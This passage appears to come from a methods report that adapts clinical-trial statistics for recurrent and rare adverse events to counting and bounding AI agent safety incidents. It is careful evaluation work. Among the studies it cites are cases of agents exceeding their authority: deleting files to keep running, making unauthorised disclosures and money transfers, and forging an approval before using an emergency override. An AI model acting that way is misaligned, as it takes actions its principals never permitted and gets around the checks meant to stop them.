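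If the hazard of failure is constant during a task, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the length at which a single run does. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites fits to METR's data in which it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Under the model's assumptions, this means the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what the single-run curves suggested.

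One of those assumptions is that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. The paper reports four preregistered experiments that tested this with two open reasoning models. In each, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Long tasks can therefore be harder from the start, which an analyst could mistake for a hazard that rises during the task. An evaluator could apply the same comparison to safety by checking whether the share of tasks with no incident in two runs matches the share with none in a single run of twice the length. The evaluator should first check whether incidents in the early steps are as common in long versions as in short ones.

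### Mistakes that follow other mistakes

Most evidence from 2026 comes from observed runs without planted events. Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), and labelled each step of the software and computer-use runs as correct or wrong. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

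Heterogeneity between runs could produce these figures on its own, although they look like strong state dependence. If 12% of software runs had a 40% chance of a mistake at every step, independently, and the other 88% had no mistakes, the next step would be wrong 40% of the time after a wrong step and 3% of the time after a correct one. Real runs probably differ less sharply than this, but the two percentages are not enough to separate the effect of differences between runs from the effect of one mistake leading to another.

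Rahman and colleagues also used language models to classify each mistake as new (a root fault) or as following from an earlier one. The share of root faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This is better evidence that one mistake leads to another, because the classification draws on what happened in each run. But agreement between two judge models was only moderate (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some decline in the share is also inevitable, since a run's first mistake cannot follow from an earlier one.

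These are again mostly task errors. A separate audit found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed resources to keep going. The hazard seems to have risen because resources ran short, which can happen without an earlier unsafe action.

### When first violations happen, and how many follow

First violations often come early. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examines 170 unsafe episodes from 12 models. In 93 of them (55%), the first unsafe behaviour came within the model's first two turns. A small, constant hazard like the one in the two-state model would spread first violations almost evenly over an episode. The early peak fits scenarios that are prone from the start, and many of these episodes involved an attacker pressuring the agent. Wang and colleagues found that the original fault occurred a median of 18% of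 the way through a run. However, they studied only failed runs, and an early fault has more time to ruin a run than a late one.

In *AgentS4D* (2026), 97.7% of 4,461 unsafe runs contained evidence of unsafe behaviour at two or more checkpoints, which are stages of a run such as planning, acting and delivering the result. A single unsafe act can leave evidence at several checkpoints, so such evidence does not show that one incident led to another.

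In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted separate events within each episode. They gave six models 210 office tasks under 16 combinations of supervisor behaviour, peer messages and memories. The share of episodes with an unauthorised disclosure was 16.5% when all three influences were neutral, 60.1% when two were harmful and 50.3% when all three were harmful. Harmful influences also raised the average number of disclosures and destructive operations per unsafe episode.

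Events per unsafe episode can rise without state dependence. If each of an episode's five steps independently had the same chance of one disclosure, the average number of disclosures per affected episode would rise from 1.07 to 1.40 as the share of episodes affected rose from 16.5% to 60.1%. Only a larger increase would suggest that one disclosure led to another, or that some episodes were more prone to disclosure than others under the same influences. In one case, an agent ran the same unauthorised procedure in all five steps, sending five external emails and transferring 600 units of money. But other agents and outside contacts kept encouraging it, so the repetition may reflect continuing pressure more than the agent's first act.

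### Violations under instructions to persist

Telling an agent to keep going can raise the number of runs with a violation by giving it more time to commit one. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule. In half of the comparison runs, they told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The share of runs with a violation rose from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it.

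The median number of tool calls rose from 22 to 41. If every call carried the same risk in every run, that increase alone would raise the 4.7% to 8.6%, almost exactly the observed rate. It would raise the 32.2% to 52%, above the observed 43.6%. Frailty can explain the shortfall. Without persistence, six models broke documented rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in at most 6.2%, so the extra calls mostly went to models that either had already broken the rule or rarely would. The calculation is rough because it applies median lengths to all runs.

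In half of the 439 pairs where only the persistent agent broke the rule, it did so before anyone had sent it back to work, so extra time after stopping cannot be the whole explanation. The initial instruction must have made agents either work longer before their first stop or take more risks.

Some violations followed a failed attempt at another. Gemma 4 26B tried to approve 14 orders in an authorised employee's name, and when the system refused, the agent released all of them through an emergency option. If the forged approval had worked, the agent would not have needed the emergency option, so blocking one unsafe action may have led directly to the next. An evaluator who counts only executed violations would record one incident here and miss its possible link to the failed attempt.

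## Repeated adverse events in clinical trials

A patient in a clinical trial can have the same adverse event several times, just as an agent can have several incidents in one run. In *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius (2020) found 73 proposed methods for analysing adverse events in trials, including several for repeated events. They report that most analyses only count the patients who had an event, although trials also collect details such as when and how often it occurred.

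### A reminder letter for children with asthma

*Open-label, cluster randomised controlled trial and economic evaluation of a brief letter* (Julious, Horspool and colleagues, 2018) reports the PLEASANT trial, which tested whether a letter could reduce the rise in doctor's visits among children with asthma after the summer holidays. The researchers randomly chose 70 of 141 medical practices to send the letter, which reminded parents in late July to keep up their child's medication. The trial covered 12,179 children. Medical contacts cluster within children and children within practices, much as unsafe actions cluster within runs and runs within test environments.

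In September, 45.2% of children in the letter group had an unscheduled contact, compared with 43.7% of the others (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.25). The correlation between children at the same practice was only 0.026. But with about 86 children per practice, the design effect is 3.2, so the 12,179 children provide about as much information as 3,800 independent ones.

Over a full year, more than 96% of children in each group had at least one contact, so that measure was no longer informative. The average number of contacts still differed, at 11.5 with the letter and 12.1 without. Julious and colleagues used a negative binomial model with a random effect for each practice, and estimated a rate ratio of 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99), or 5% fewer contacts with the letter. A Poisson model would have been a poor choice because too many children had no contacts. Children in the control group averaged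 4.43 contacts from September to December. With that average, a Poisson model predicts that 1.2% would have none, but 11.6% had none.

The definition of an event was also a problem. The letter raised the number of prescriptions children collected in August by 31%, as intended. But the trial coded collecting an asthma prescription as an unscheduled contact, so part of the letter's success may have counted against it. Evaluators of agents could make the same mistake by counting every query about a restricted folder as an incident. An instruction to check permissions first would then seem to make the agent less safe.

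### What each method estimates

Kuramoto, Sobolev and Donaldson (2008), in *On reporting results from randomized controlled trials with recurrent events*, applied the main methods to one simulated trial of a fall-prevention programme, with 250 older people in each group. They set the true rate for the control group at 7.7 falls per 1,000 days. For the treated group, they set it at 5.3 until a person's first fall and 3.3 afterwards, so the true rate ratio was 0.69 for the first fall and 0.43 for every later one.

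| Method | What it estimates | Treated against control |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any event | Chance of at least one fall in the year | 81% against 91% |
| Negative binomial | Ratio of average rates, if each person's rate is constant | 0.55 (0.48 to 0.63) |
| Andersen-Gill with robust errors | Ratio of average rates, which may vary over time | 0.55 (0.48 to 0.62) |
| Conditional model | Ratio for the next fall, among people with equally many falls so far | 0.68, 0.46, 0.53 and 0.50 for falls 1 to 4 |
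| Marginal model | Ratio for reaching a given number of falls, counted from the start | 0.68, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.20 for falls 1 to 4 |
| Mean cumulative function | Average number of falls per person by a given day | 1.5 against 2.7 after a year |

The Andersen-Gill model extends Cox regression, which estimates a ratio of hazards without assuming how the hazard changes over time. Everyone stays at risk after an event, and the basic version assumes that earlier events do not affect the risk of later ones. Robust standard errors, clustered by person, relax this assumption. According to *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints*, the robust version gives the same estimate as the basic one but a different standard error if a person's events are related.

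The conditional model, which Prentice, Williams and Peterson introduced in 1981, has a separate baseline hazard for each event number. A person becomes at risk of a third fall only after the second. The marginal model treats everyone as at risk of a third fall from the first day, which makes its results easy to misread. Its hazard ratios drop from 0.68 to 0.20 over successive falls, although the true effect was the same for every fall after the first. Kuramoto and colleagues explain that the drop reflects fewer falls overall, not a treatment that works better with each fall.

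A frailty model gives each person or cluster a multiplier on their event rate. It estimates how much the multipliers vary and the effect of treatment among people with the same multiplier. The negative binomial model is a simple case in which rates are constant over time.

For agents, the "treatment" might be a new instruction or a new version of the model. An evaluator who wants to know how many incidents the change prevents needs the average rate or the mean cumulative function. The conditional model is for a narrower question, such as whether a warning after the first incident reduces the risk of another.

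### The 2025 re-analysis

*Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials* (Grant and Julious, 2025) re-analysed PLEASANT with a conditional frailty model. The model uses a separate baseline hazard for each contact number, measures time from the child's previous contact, and gives each practice its own multiplier. The table shows the ratios for all medical contacts, scheduled and unscheduled.

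| Period | Julious and colleagues, negative binomial | Grant and Julious, conditional frailty |
|---|---|---|
| September | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| September to December | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.02) | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01) |
| September to August | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.01) |

The original intervals were up to 1.5 times as wide as the new ones. But the new estimates are also closer to 1, and the reduction over the full year is no longer statistically significant.

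One reason may be that the two models estimate different things. The conditional model compares children who have had the same number of contacts so far. If the letter prevents an early contact that would have led to others, the conditional model leaves out the benefit of avoiding those later contacts. Kuramoto and colleagues warn that methods that condition on earlier events can underestimate a treatment's effect for this reason.

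The narrower intervals may also be too narrow, because Grant and Julious gave multipliers to practices but not to children. Rates typically varied by only about 11% between practices from September to December, and children varied much more. The model captures some of this variation by adjusting for contacts in the previous year, but two children with three contacts each can still differ in how prone they are to a fourth. Grant and Julious criticise the negative binomial for treating observations as independent, but it does give each child its own rate.

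Another problem is that, in the paper's table of children at risk from September to December, the 2,304 children without a contact leave the analysis on day 0 and so contribute no time at risk. This probably changed the ratio little, because about 80% of each group had a contact, but the problem would be severe for rare incidents. An evaluator who handled AISI's data this way would discard 112 of the 122 runs. Runs without an incident have to stay in the analysis until their last step.

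Grant and Julious also estimated a separate ratio for each contact from the first to the twelfth. The ratio was 1.04 for the first and 0.80 (0.68 to 0.94) for the twelfth, and they suggest that the letter may help most among children with many contacts. The evidence for this is weak, because only 808 of 11,564 children were at risk of a twelfth contact and the smallest of the twelve p-values, 0.006, is above the 0.004 threshold that would correct for twelve comparisons.

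Such comparisons also lose the protection of randomisation, because the treatment can affect who has a first event. *The effect of omitted covariates* gives counts from a trial of an inhaled drug for cystic fibrosis. The drug reduced the share of patients with at least one flare-up from 43% to 32%. But among patients who had one, 38% of the treated group had another, compared with 30% of the placebo group. This difference could be due to chance, or to selection if the drug prevented flare-ups mainly in milder cases and left the more severe ones in the comparison. Similarly, a new instruction that prevents incidents on easy tasks could appear to make second incidents more likely.

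### Adjusting for rare events

Regression estimates become biased and unstable when events are few. If one group has no events, the estimated log ratio is infinite. Firth's adjustment multiplies the likelihood by a penalty,

L*(β) = L(β) · |I(β)|^(1/2),

where L(β) is the likelihood of the coefficients β and |I(β)| is the determinant of the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine them. The penalty pulls extreme estimates back towards moderate values. In a simple comparison of two shares, it amounts to adding half a run to each of the four counts. Suppose 3 of 50 runs are affected without a new instruction and 0 of 50 with it. The ordinary odds ratio is 0, while the adjusted one is (0.5/50.5)/(3.5/47.5), or about 0.13.

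Grant and Julious needed this adjustment only for August prescriptions, when few children collected more than one. For August 2013 they estimated a 29.6% increase, close to the original estimate of 31%. They suggest using the adjustment if fewer than about 1% of participants have repeated events, or if there are fewer than about 20 such participants for each predictor in the model. In AISI's exercise, only three or four runs seem to have had more than one incident, so by the second criterion even a model with one predictor would need the adjustment. The adjustment would reduce the bias, but the estimate would still be based on three or four runs.

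### The mean cumulative function for five runs

The mean cumulative function (MCF) is the average number of incidents per run up to a given step. At each step s with an incident, the analyst divides the number of incidents, eₛ, by the number of runs still going, nₛ, and adds up the results:

MCF(t) = Σ eₛ/nₛ over all steps s up to t.

A run still counts in nₛ after its first incident, whereas it is excluded from the Kaplan-Meier calculation from then on. The next table shows five invented runs, one of which the evaluator stopped early.

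| Run | Steps with an incident | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 70 | 100 |
| B | none | 100 |
| C | 40 | 50 (stopped) |
| D | 80 | 100 |
| E | none | 100 |

1. At steps 20, 30 and 40, five runs are going, so each incident adds 1/5 and the MCF reaches 0.60.
2. Run C stops at step 50, which leaves four runs.
3. At steps 70 and 80, each incident adds 1/4, so the MCF reaches 0.85 and then 1.10.

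The estimate is 1.10 incidents per 100-step run. Dividing five incidents by five runs gives 1.00, as if run C had completed its last 50 steps without another incident.

The calculation assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to future incidents. That was plausible in PLEASANT, where practices left the database when they changed software. But a run often ends because of something the agent did. If a monitor halted run C because of its incident, the other four runs may not be good evidence of what it would have done next. If run C ended because the agent had deleted the files it was working on, no further incident was possible, so the run should stay in the denominator and the answer is 1.00.

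The MCF can also show when a difference arises. In PLEASANT, the two groups had similar curves until about the start of November, when the letter group began to accumulate contacts more slowly, which a single ratio for September to December does not show.

### Unequal proneness and changing effects

Patson, Mukaka and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events*, object that the mean cumulative function (MCF) does not model differences between patients or dependence between events in the same patient. This does not bias the estimated average, but its confidence interval must treat whole patients (or runs) as the units. An analyst who wants to estimate how much patients differ needs a frailty model.

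Patson and colleagues tested three such models on simulated drug trials with 300 or 500 patients and up to four adverse events each. They varied how much patients differed and whether the drug's effect grew, shrank or stayed constant. This gave 18 scenarios, each with 1,000 simulated trials. One model assumed a constant hazard ratio. The other two let the ratio change, and differed in how closely they could follow the shape of the baseline hazard.

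The flexible models underestimated how much patients differed. When the true variance of the multipliers was 0.75 and there were 500 patients, the simpler flexible model's estimate was too low by about 0.22, and its 95% intervals contained the true variance only 59% to 62% of the time. Coverage was 68% to 69% for the more detailed flexible model and about 93% for the constant-ratio model. With 300 patients, the simpler flexible model's coverage was higher, at 76% to 77%, because its intervals were wider while the bias was the same. When the true variance was 0.25, all three models had coverage of at least 95%.

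The ranking reversed for the drug's effect. When the effect changed over time, the constant-ratio model's estimate of the hazard ratio at three months was biased by 2% to 4%, compared with at most about 1% for the flexible models. Patson and colleagues recommend a flexible model when the hazard ratio matters most and the effect changes. However, the bias in these scenarios was small compared with the chance variation between simulated trials (about 7% to 11%), and the flexible models were 9% to 20% less precise.

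Patson and colleagues also gave the constant-ratio model the correct shape for the baseline hazard, an advantage it might lack in practice. They did not test the Andersen-Gill or conditional models, so their results don't help in choosing between them.

The paper then analysed a real trial of malaria prevention in which 474 of 600 pregnant women had at least one adverse event. The estimated variance of the multipliers ranged from 0.03 to 0.64 depending on the model, while the overall hazard ratio between the two drugs ranged only from 1.26 to 1.40. An evaluator with similar data could say with some confidence which of two agents has more incidents, but not how unevenly the risk is spread across runs.

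### Time inside an episode is not time at risk

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lung disease with flare-ups that can last for weeks. Doctors treat a worsening of symptoms during recovery as part of the same flare-up, so a patient cannot start a new one until the old one is over. Most trials still divide the number of flare-ups by the total time in the trial. *Misspecification of at‐risk periods and distributional assumptions in estimating COPD exacerbation rates* (Law, Sweeting and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a patient with two flare-ups in a year, each lasting a month. The usual method gives a rate of 2 per year. But the patient was at risk of a new flare-up for only ten months, so the rate per year at risk is 2/(10/12) = 2.4.

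If r is the rate per unit of total time and d is the average duration of an episode, the rate per unit of time at risk is about r/(1 − r·d).

Counting time spent in a flare-up as time at risk can hide part of a treatment's effect. If patients on placebo have more or longer flare-ups, they spend more time unable to start another, which lowers their apparent rate. Law and colleagues re-analysed a trial of the antibiotic erythromycin, which recorded 81 flare-ups on the drug and 125 on placebo. The rate ratio was 0.61 (0.39 to 0.96) using total time and 0.54 (0.33 to 0.89) using time at risk. That change is uncertain because they used the group average for the fifth of flare-ups whose duration was unknown. In their simulations, the usual method of dividing by total time was off by at most about 5%, always towards no difference.

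When agent incidents are rare, excluding actions taken during an ongoing incident from the count of actions at risk usually changes the overall incident rate very little. With one incident per 10,000 actions and ten actions per incident, the rate changes by about 0.1%. The exclusion matters more when estimating how quickly agents start new incidents in affected runs, where one long break-in can take up most of the actions.

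### When consecutive unsafe actions are one incident

Law and colleagues recommend that every trial protocol define in advance when an episode begins and ends. Some COPD trials end a flare-up after a set number of days without symptoms. The same idea gives a rule for agents:

1. An incident begins with the first action that meets the written definition of unsafe.
2. Later unsafe actions belong to the same incident if they pursue the same unauthorised aim against the same target.
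3. The incident ends when the agent has taken a set number of actions, say 20, without an unsafe one, although it could have continued.
4. Any unsafe action after that begins a new incident. So does an unsafe action against a new target, even if the earlier incident is still going.

Suppose an agent commits unsafe acts against one target at steps 10, 12, 15, 40, 41 and 90 of a 100-step run. Under this rule, these acts form three incidents, beginning at steps 10, 40 and 90. The agent is at risk of beginning a new incident against this target only in steps 1 to 10, 36 to 40 and 62 to 90, a total of 44 steps. The rate is therefore 3 incidents per 100 steps overall, but 6.8 per 100 steps at risk.

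The choice of 20 safe actions is arbitrary, and it affects the count. If a single safe action ended an incident, the same run would have five incidents. Requiring 30 safe actions would give two, and requiring 50 would give one. Evaluators should fix the number before they look at the data, and also report the count under a smaller and a larger number. They may also need a human reviewer for borderline cases, as Law and colleagues advise for flare-ups that overlap or come close together.

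Merging actions discards information about severity. An agent that keeps up one break-in for 80 steps has fewer incidents than an agent that makes two brief attempts and drops both. Phillips and colleagues list methods that estimate the average total duration of adverse events per patient, and evaluators could similarly report the number of steps spent inside incidents. They should also keep the unmerged record of actions. When Gemma 4 26B forged an approval and then used an emergency option to release the same orders, the rule would count one incident, and only the unmerged record would show that the agent used the emergency option after the forgery failed.

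### Where runs differ from patients

Unlike patients in a trial, who differ biologically, runs of one model all use the same weights. Some runs are more prone to unsafe behaviour than others because of the tasks, the instructions and chance. A frailty variance estimated from these runs describes variation from those sources, and it may not hold for the next version of the model.

Runs with the same prompt also have more in common than children at the same medical practice. The practices in PLEASANT had similar rates, but one mistake in a prompt can affect every run that uses it, as apparently happened on AISI's harder network. Testing a new prompt in one environment and the old prompt in another is equivalent to a trial with one practice in each group, however many runs there are.

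The evaluator can use both prompts in both environments. An agent can attempt the same task many times under each condition, whereas a child can live through the same autumn only once, either with the letter or without it. The evaluator can also avoid the selection problem in conditional models by saving each run at its first incident, restarting many copies from that point, and adding a warning to a random half of them. Both halves then have the same history, so a difference in later incidents must come from the warning or from chance. This works only if the evaluator can restore everything the agent has changed, which is feasible in a simulated network but not on the public internet.

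## Trials with no adverse events, and how many runs a bound needs

Models of repeated events can't be fitted to data with no events. In *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) found no adverse events related to the varnish, a coating that helps prevent decay in young children's teeth. They combined three trials in which 2,424 children received 10,249 applications, an average of 4.2 each. After each application, staff tried to reach a parent and ask whether the child had since needed medical care. They reached a parent after 8,548 applications and recorded nine cases that had needed care, including flu, pneumonia and frostbite, each in a different child. The investigators judged all nine unrelated to the varnish.

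If applications are independent, the upper bound from the rule of three is 3/8,548, or 0.035% per application. But a child who is allergic to an ingredient may react every time, so outcomes for the same child may be correlated. Garcia and colleagues could not estimate this correlation, ρ, because its formula gives 0/0 when there are no events. They instead reported bounds for three values of ρ. These bounds match the rule of three multiplied by the design effect for clusters of 4.2 applications.

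| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Upper bound on the rate per application |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.035% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.092% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.148% |

The unknown ρ has little effect on the bound here because the clusters are small. For an agent that takes 50 actions per run, the same approach would give bounds that differ by a factor of 50, depending on ρ.

Children also shared sites (52 preschool centres, 26 housing developments and two clinics). Garcia and colleagues say this calls for an adjustment, but their cluster size accounts only for repeated applications to the same child. If reactions depended entirely on something shared within a site, such as a bad batch of varnish, the trials would provide at most 80 independent observations and the bound would be 3.7%. This is an extreme case, but observing no reactions doesn't rule it out.

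The zero also depends on the definition of an event. One parent reported a rash near the child's mouth after the first application and again after the seventh, but the child didn't see a doctor. Another reported blisters after two applications, but only six months later. Both reports are weak evidence that reactions recur in the same child, which would make ρ greater than zero.

Follow-up probably missed events too. In the Boston trial, staff reached parents 3,912 times to ask about the week after an application, and recorded no medical visits for any reason. If young children saw a doctor for illness even once a year, those weeks would have included about 75 visits. Agent evaluators can run a similar check by planting known incidents in the logs and counting how many the monitor finds.

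### The size of a clean test

The equation behind the rule of three, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, also gives the size of a clean test. To show with 95% confidence that the share of runs affected is below p, the evaluator needs n independent runs, all clean, where

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this formula to plan small trials. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with that treatment is below 31% with 90% confidence. For 95% confidence, the trial would need nine patients.

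An evaluator can also decide in advance to tolerate one or two affected runs. The required n is then the smallest number of runs that would give at most a 5% chance of seeing that many affected runs or fewer if the true share of affected runs were at the limit.

| Affected runs allowed | Runs for a limit of 1% | Runs for a limit of 0.1% | Runs for a limit of 0.01% | Chance of passing if the true share is a tenth of the limit |
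|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 | 97% |

A test that allows no affected runs needs the fewest runs, but it fails many acceptable agents. An agent whose true share of affected runs is half the limit passes only 22% of the time. Allowing two affected runs raises that chance to 39% but roughly doubles the number of runs needed. A developer who expects the agent to be only slightly safer than the limit should therefore plan for a much larger test than any in the table. At a limit of one in a million, even a test that allows no affected runs takes three million runs, so researchers look for ways to forecast rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen.

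The evaluator must choose the row before testing. If someone plans 2,995 runs but extends the test to 4,742 after finding one affected run, an agent with a true share of exactly 0.1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, give a similar table for automatic control software. For a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, the table requires 45, 77 or 105 episodes if zero, one or two fail. They suggest testing adaptively, adding episodes only while a pass remains possible. But if testers extend from 45 to 77 episodes after one failure, software with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 14.5% of the time instead of the stated 10%. Adaptive testing is legitimate, but it needs larger samples at each stage to keep the error rate down.

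When a failure rate is close to the limit, chance can decide whether a system passes, even in a large test. GS and colleagues ran one simulated car controller for 10,000 episodes under each of several conditions. It failed in 4.60% of episodes without added noise and in 4.44% with slight noise in its actions. The upper bounds were 5.10% and 4.93%, so the controller met the 5% limit with noise, the harder condition, but not without it. The difference between the two failure rates is well within chance variation.

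If the monitor misses some affected runs, a clean result is weaker evidence. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, lists methods that account for tests that miss some infected animals. In the simplest case, p is multiplied by the share of affected runs that the monitor catches. For a limit of 0.1%, the number of runs required rises from 2,995 to 3,744 if the monitor catches 80% of affected runs, and to 5,990 if it catches half.

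Evaluators often look for several kinds of incident at once. If none of them occurs, the bound for all kinds together also covers each kind separately. The problem is harder when some kinds occur and others don't. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) deals with such problems, in which many events are possible and the goal is a guarantee for those that did not appear. A simple approach is to divide the 5% error among the kinds. With ten kinds, the bound for each unseen kind is then about 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

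A bound also takes far fewer trials than an estimate. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 40% of its value, McGrath and Burke calculate that an evaluator needs 24,000 to 34,000 independent trials, depending on the type of interval. Estimating a rate of 0.01% takes ten times as many. They define the margin relative to the rate because a fixed margin can be meaningless for rare events. For example, 0.1% plus or minus four percentage points covers every rate from zero to 4.1%.

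### Why the design effect misleads at zero events

The table above treats runs as the unit, so clustering of actions within runs does not affect it. A bound on the rate per action does depend on that clustering. Suppose the limit is 0.001 unsafe actions per action, each run has 50 actions, and ρ within runs is 0.2. If actions were independent, 60 clean runs would be enough. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, which suggests about 650 runs. The beta-binomial model gives a third answer:

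1. Since ρ = 1/(α + β + 1), a ρ of 0.2 means α + β = 4. A mean of 0.001 then gives α = 0.004 and β = 3.996.
2. The probability that a run is clean is the product of (3.996 + j)/(4 + j) for j from 0 to 49, which is 0.9892. About 1.08% of runs are therefore affected.
3. The required number of clean runs is ln(0.05)/ln(0.9892), or about 275.

Bay and Yearick (2026) explain the discrepancy in *When More Sampling Hurts*, a study of repeated attempts by language models at the same problem. The design effect is exact for the variance of an average, but the chance of at least one event depends on the whole distribution of rates across clusters, which ρ does not determine.

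In this example, an affected run has 4.6 unsafe actions on average, so the evaluator needs about 4.6 times as many runs to find one as they would if unsafe actions were independent. If we average over unsafe actions instead of affected runs, the number per run is about 10.8. The design effect comes from this second average, because the variance gives extra weight to the worst runs. The extra unsafe actions in those runs make an estimated average much less precise, but when the evaluator is checking whether there were any unsafe actions at all, a run with 30 counts the same as a run with one.

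Other distributions with the same mean and the same ρ of 0.2 give very different answers.

| How the risk is distributed | Share of runs affected | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One run in 5,000 is unsafe at every action, and the rest have a rate of 0.0008 | 3.9% | 75 |
| Rates follow a beta distribution | 1.1% | 275 |
| One run in 200 is unsafe at 20% of its actions, and the rest are never unsafe | 0.5% | 600 |

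The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that no distribution with this mean and ρ requires more than about 650 clean runs. The design effect is therefore a cautious choice for someone who knows ρ but not the shape of the distribution. The choice of method makes some difference even in the varnish trials. If each child had exactly four follow-ups, the bound at ρ = 0.5 would be 0.088% with the design effect and 0.067% with the beta-binomial.

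Clean runs give no information about the within-run correlation ρ, because a long series of zeros is compatible with any value. In the beta-binomial, the number of clean runs needed for the same bound is 121 for ρ = 0.05, 275 for 0.2, 666 for 0.5 and 2,995 for 1. An evaluator can take ρ from a similar agent that did have incidents, but the bound is then reliable only to the extent that the two agents are alike.

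The evaluator can avoid this problem by stating the result per run. If runs are independent, 275 clean runs give an upper bound of 1.08% on the share of runs affected, whatever the value of ρ within runs. When all runs have the same length, the rate per action cannot exceed the share of runs affected, so 1.08% also bounds the rate per action, with no assumption about ρ. This bound is eleven times the 0.1% that the beta-binomial gives for the same 275 runs, and the difference comes entirely from the ρ and the shape that the beta-binomial assumes.

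### More runs, longer runs or more environments

An evaluator could divide a fixed budget of 13,750 actions into many short runs or a few long ones. The next table gives the upper bound on the rate per action if all runs are clean, using the beta-binomial with ρ = 0.2.

| Runs | Actions per run | Upper bound on the rate per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 10 | 0.04% |
| 275 | 50 | 0.10% |
| 55 | 250 | 0.32% |

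Longer runs help little because a run that has been safe for 50 actions is probably not prone to incidents. Doubling run length from 50 to 100 actions raises the share of runs with at least one incident only from 1.08% to 1.34%. To estimate an average, Bay and Yearick recommend making about 1/ρ attempts per problem and using the rest of the budget on new problems. This limit does not apply when the goal is to find at least one success, but extra attempts per cluster soon add little when most clusters have a rate near zero.

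The short runs look best only because the beta-binomial gives every action in a run the same chance of an incident. Some incidents can happen only late in a run, for instance when resources are low or the agent forgets a rule from earlier in the conversation. Ten-action runs would never reveal these incidents, however many the evaluator ran. Test runs should therefore be about as long as runs in real use, and the evaluator should use the rest of the budget for more runs of that length.

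Runs in the same environment also resemble each other. The next table gives the upper bound on the share of runs affected when all 3,000 runs are clean, by the number of environments covered and by ρ between runs in the same environment.

| Environments | Runs in each | Bound if ρ = 0 | Bound if ρ = 0.1 | Bound if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 300 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 1.0% |
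| 30 | 100 | 0.10% | 0.44% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.10% | 0.93% | 26% |

With one run per environment, the bound does not depend on ρ, but environments take time to build. For estimating an average, the standard formula for the best number of runs per environment is √((C/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ), where C is the cost of an environment and c is the cost of a run. If an environment costs as much as 100 runs and ρ is 0.1, the formula gives 30 runs per environment.

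When ρ is small and clusters are expensive, a few large clusters can be the cheapest choice. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* tabulates plans for accepting or rejecting a service from a small sample. At ρ = 0.01, a plan with five clusters needs 20 samples in total and one with two clusters needs 26. But with costs that work out at $500 per cluster and $10 per sample, the two-cluster plan costs $1,260 and the five-cluster plan $2,700. The saving depends on the low ρ. An evaluator who assumed without evidence that ρ = 0.01 for agents could end up testing in only two environments and getting a bound that is nearly uninformative.

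Veterinary researchers who need to show that a country is free of a disease often specify what they want to rule out instead of assuming a ρ. In methods Stevenson lists, they choose a share of infected herds and a share of infected animals within an infected herd. An evaluator could similarly try to rule out a fault that exists in 10% of environments and affects 5% of runs there. That takes 598 environments with one clean run each, 57 environments with 14 clean runs each (798 runs), or 30 environments with 59 clean runs each (1,770 runs). These figures still depend on the chosen percentages, but a reader can more easily judge whether such a fault is worth ruling out than whether 0.1 is the right correlation.

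Repeat runs are more useful when the claim concerns a fixed set of tests. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, when the budget allows only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the runs of each task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but the evaluator cannot know that they agree without repeating some. Compared with choosing 1,100 of the planned runs at random, this design gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

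This method was designed for average scores and suits rare incidents poorly. Even if all the repeated pairs agreed, the simpler of the two intervals Cheng and colleagues propose would extend about one percentage point on either side of the average. By contrast, if 1,100 runs chosen at random from the same 4,400 were all clean, the exact bound would be below 0.3%.

### Telling two models apart

Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more runs than showing that either is below a limit. To compare affected shares p₁ and p₂, with their average written p̄, the usual formula for the number of runs per model is

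n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)².

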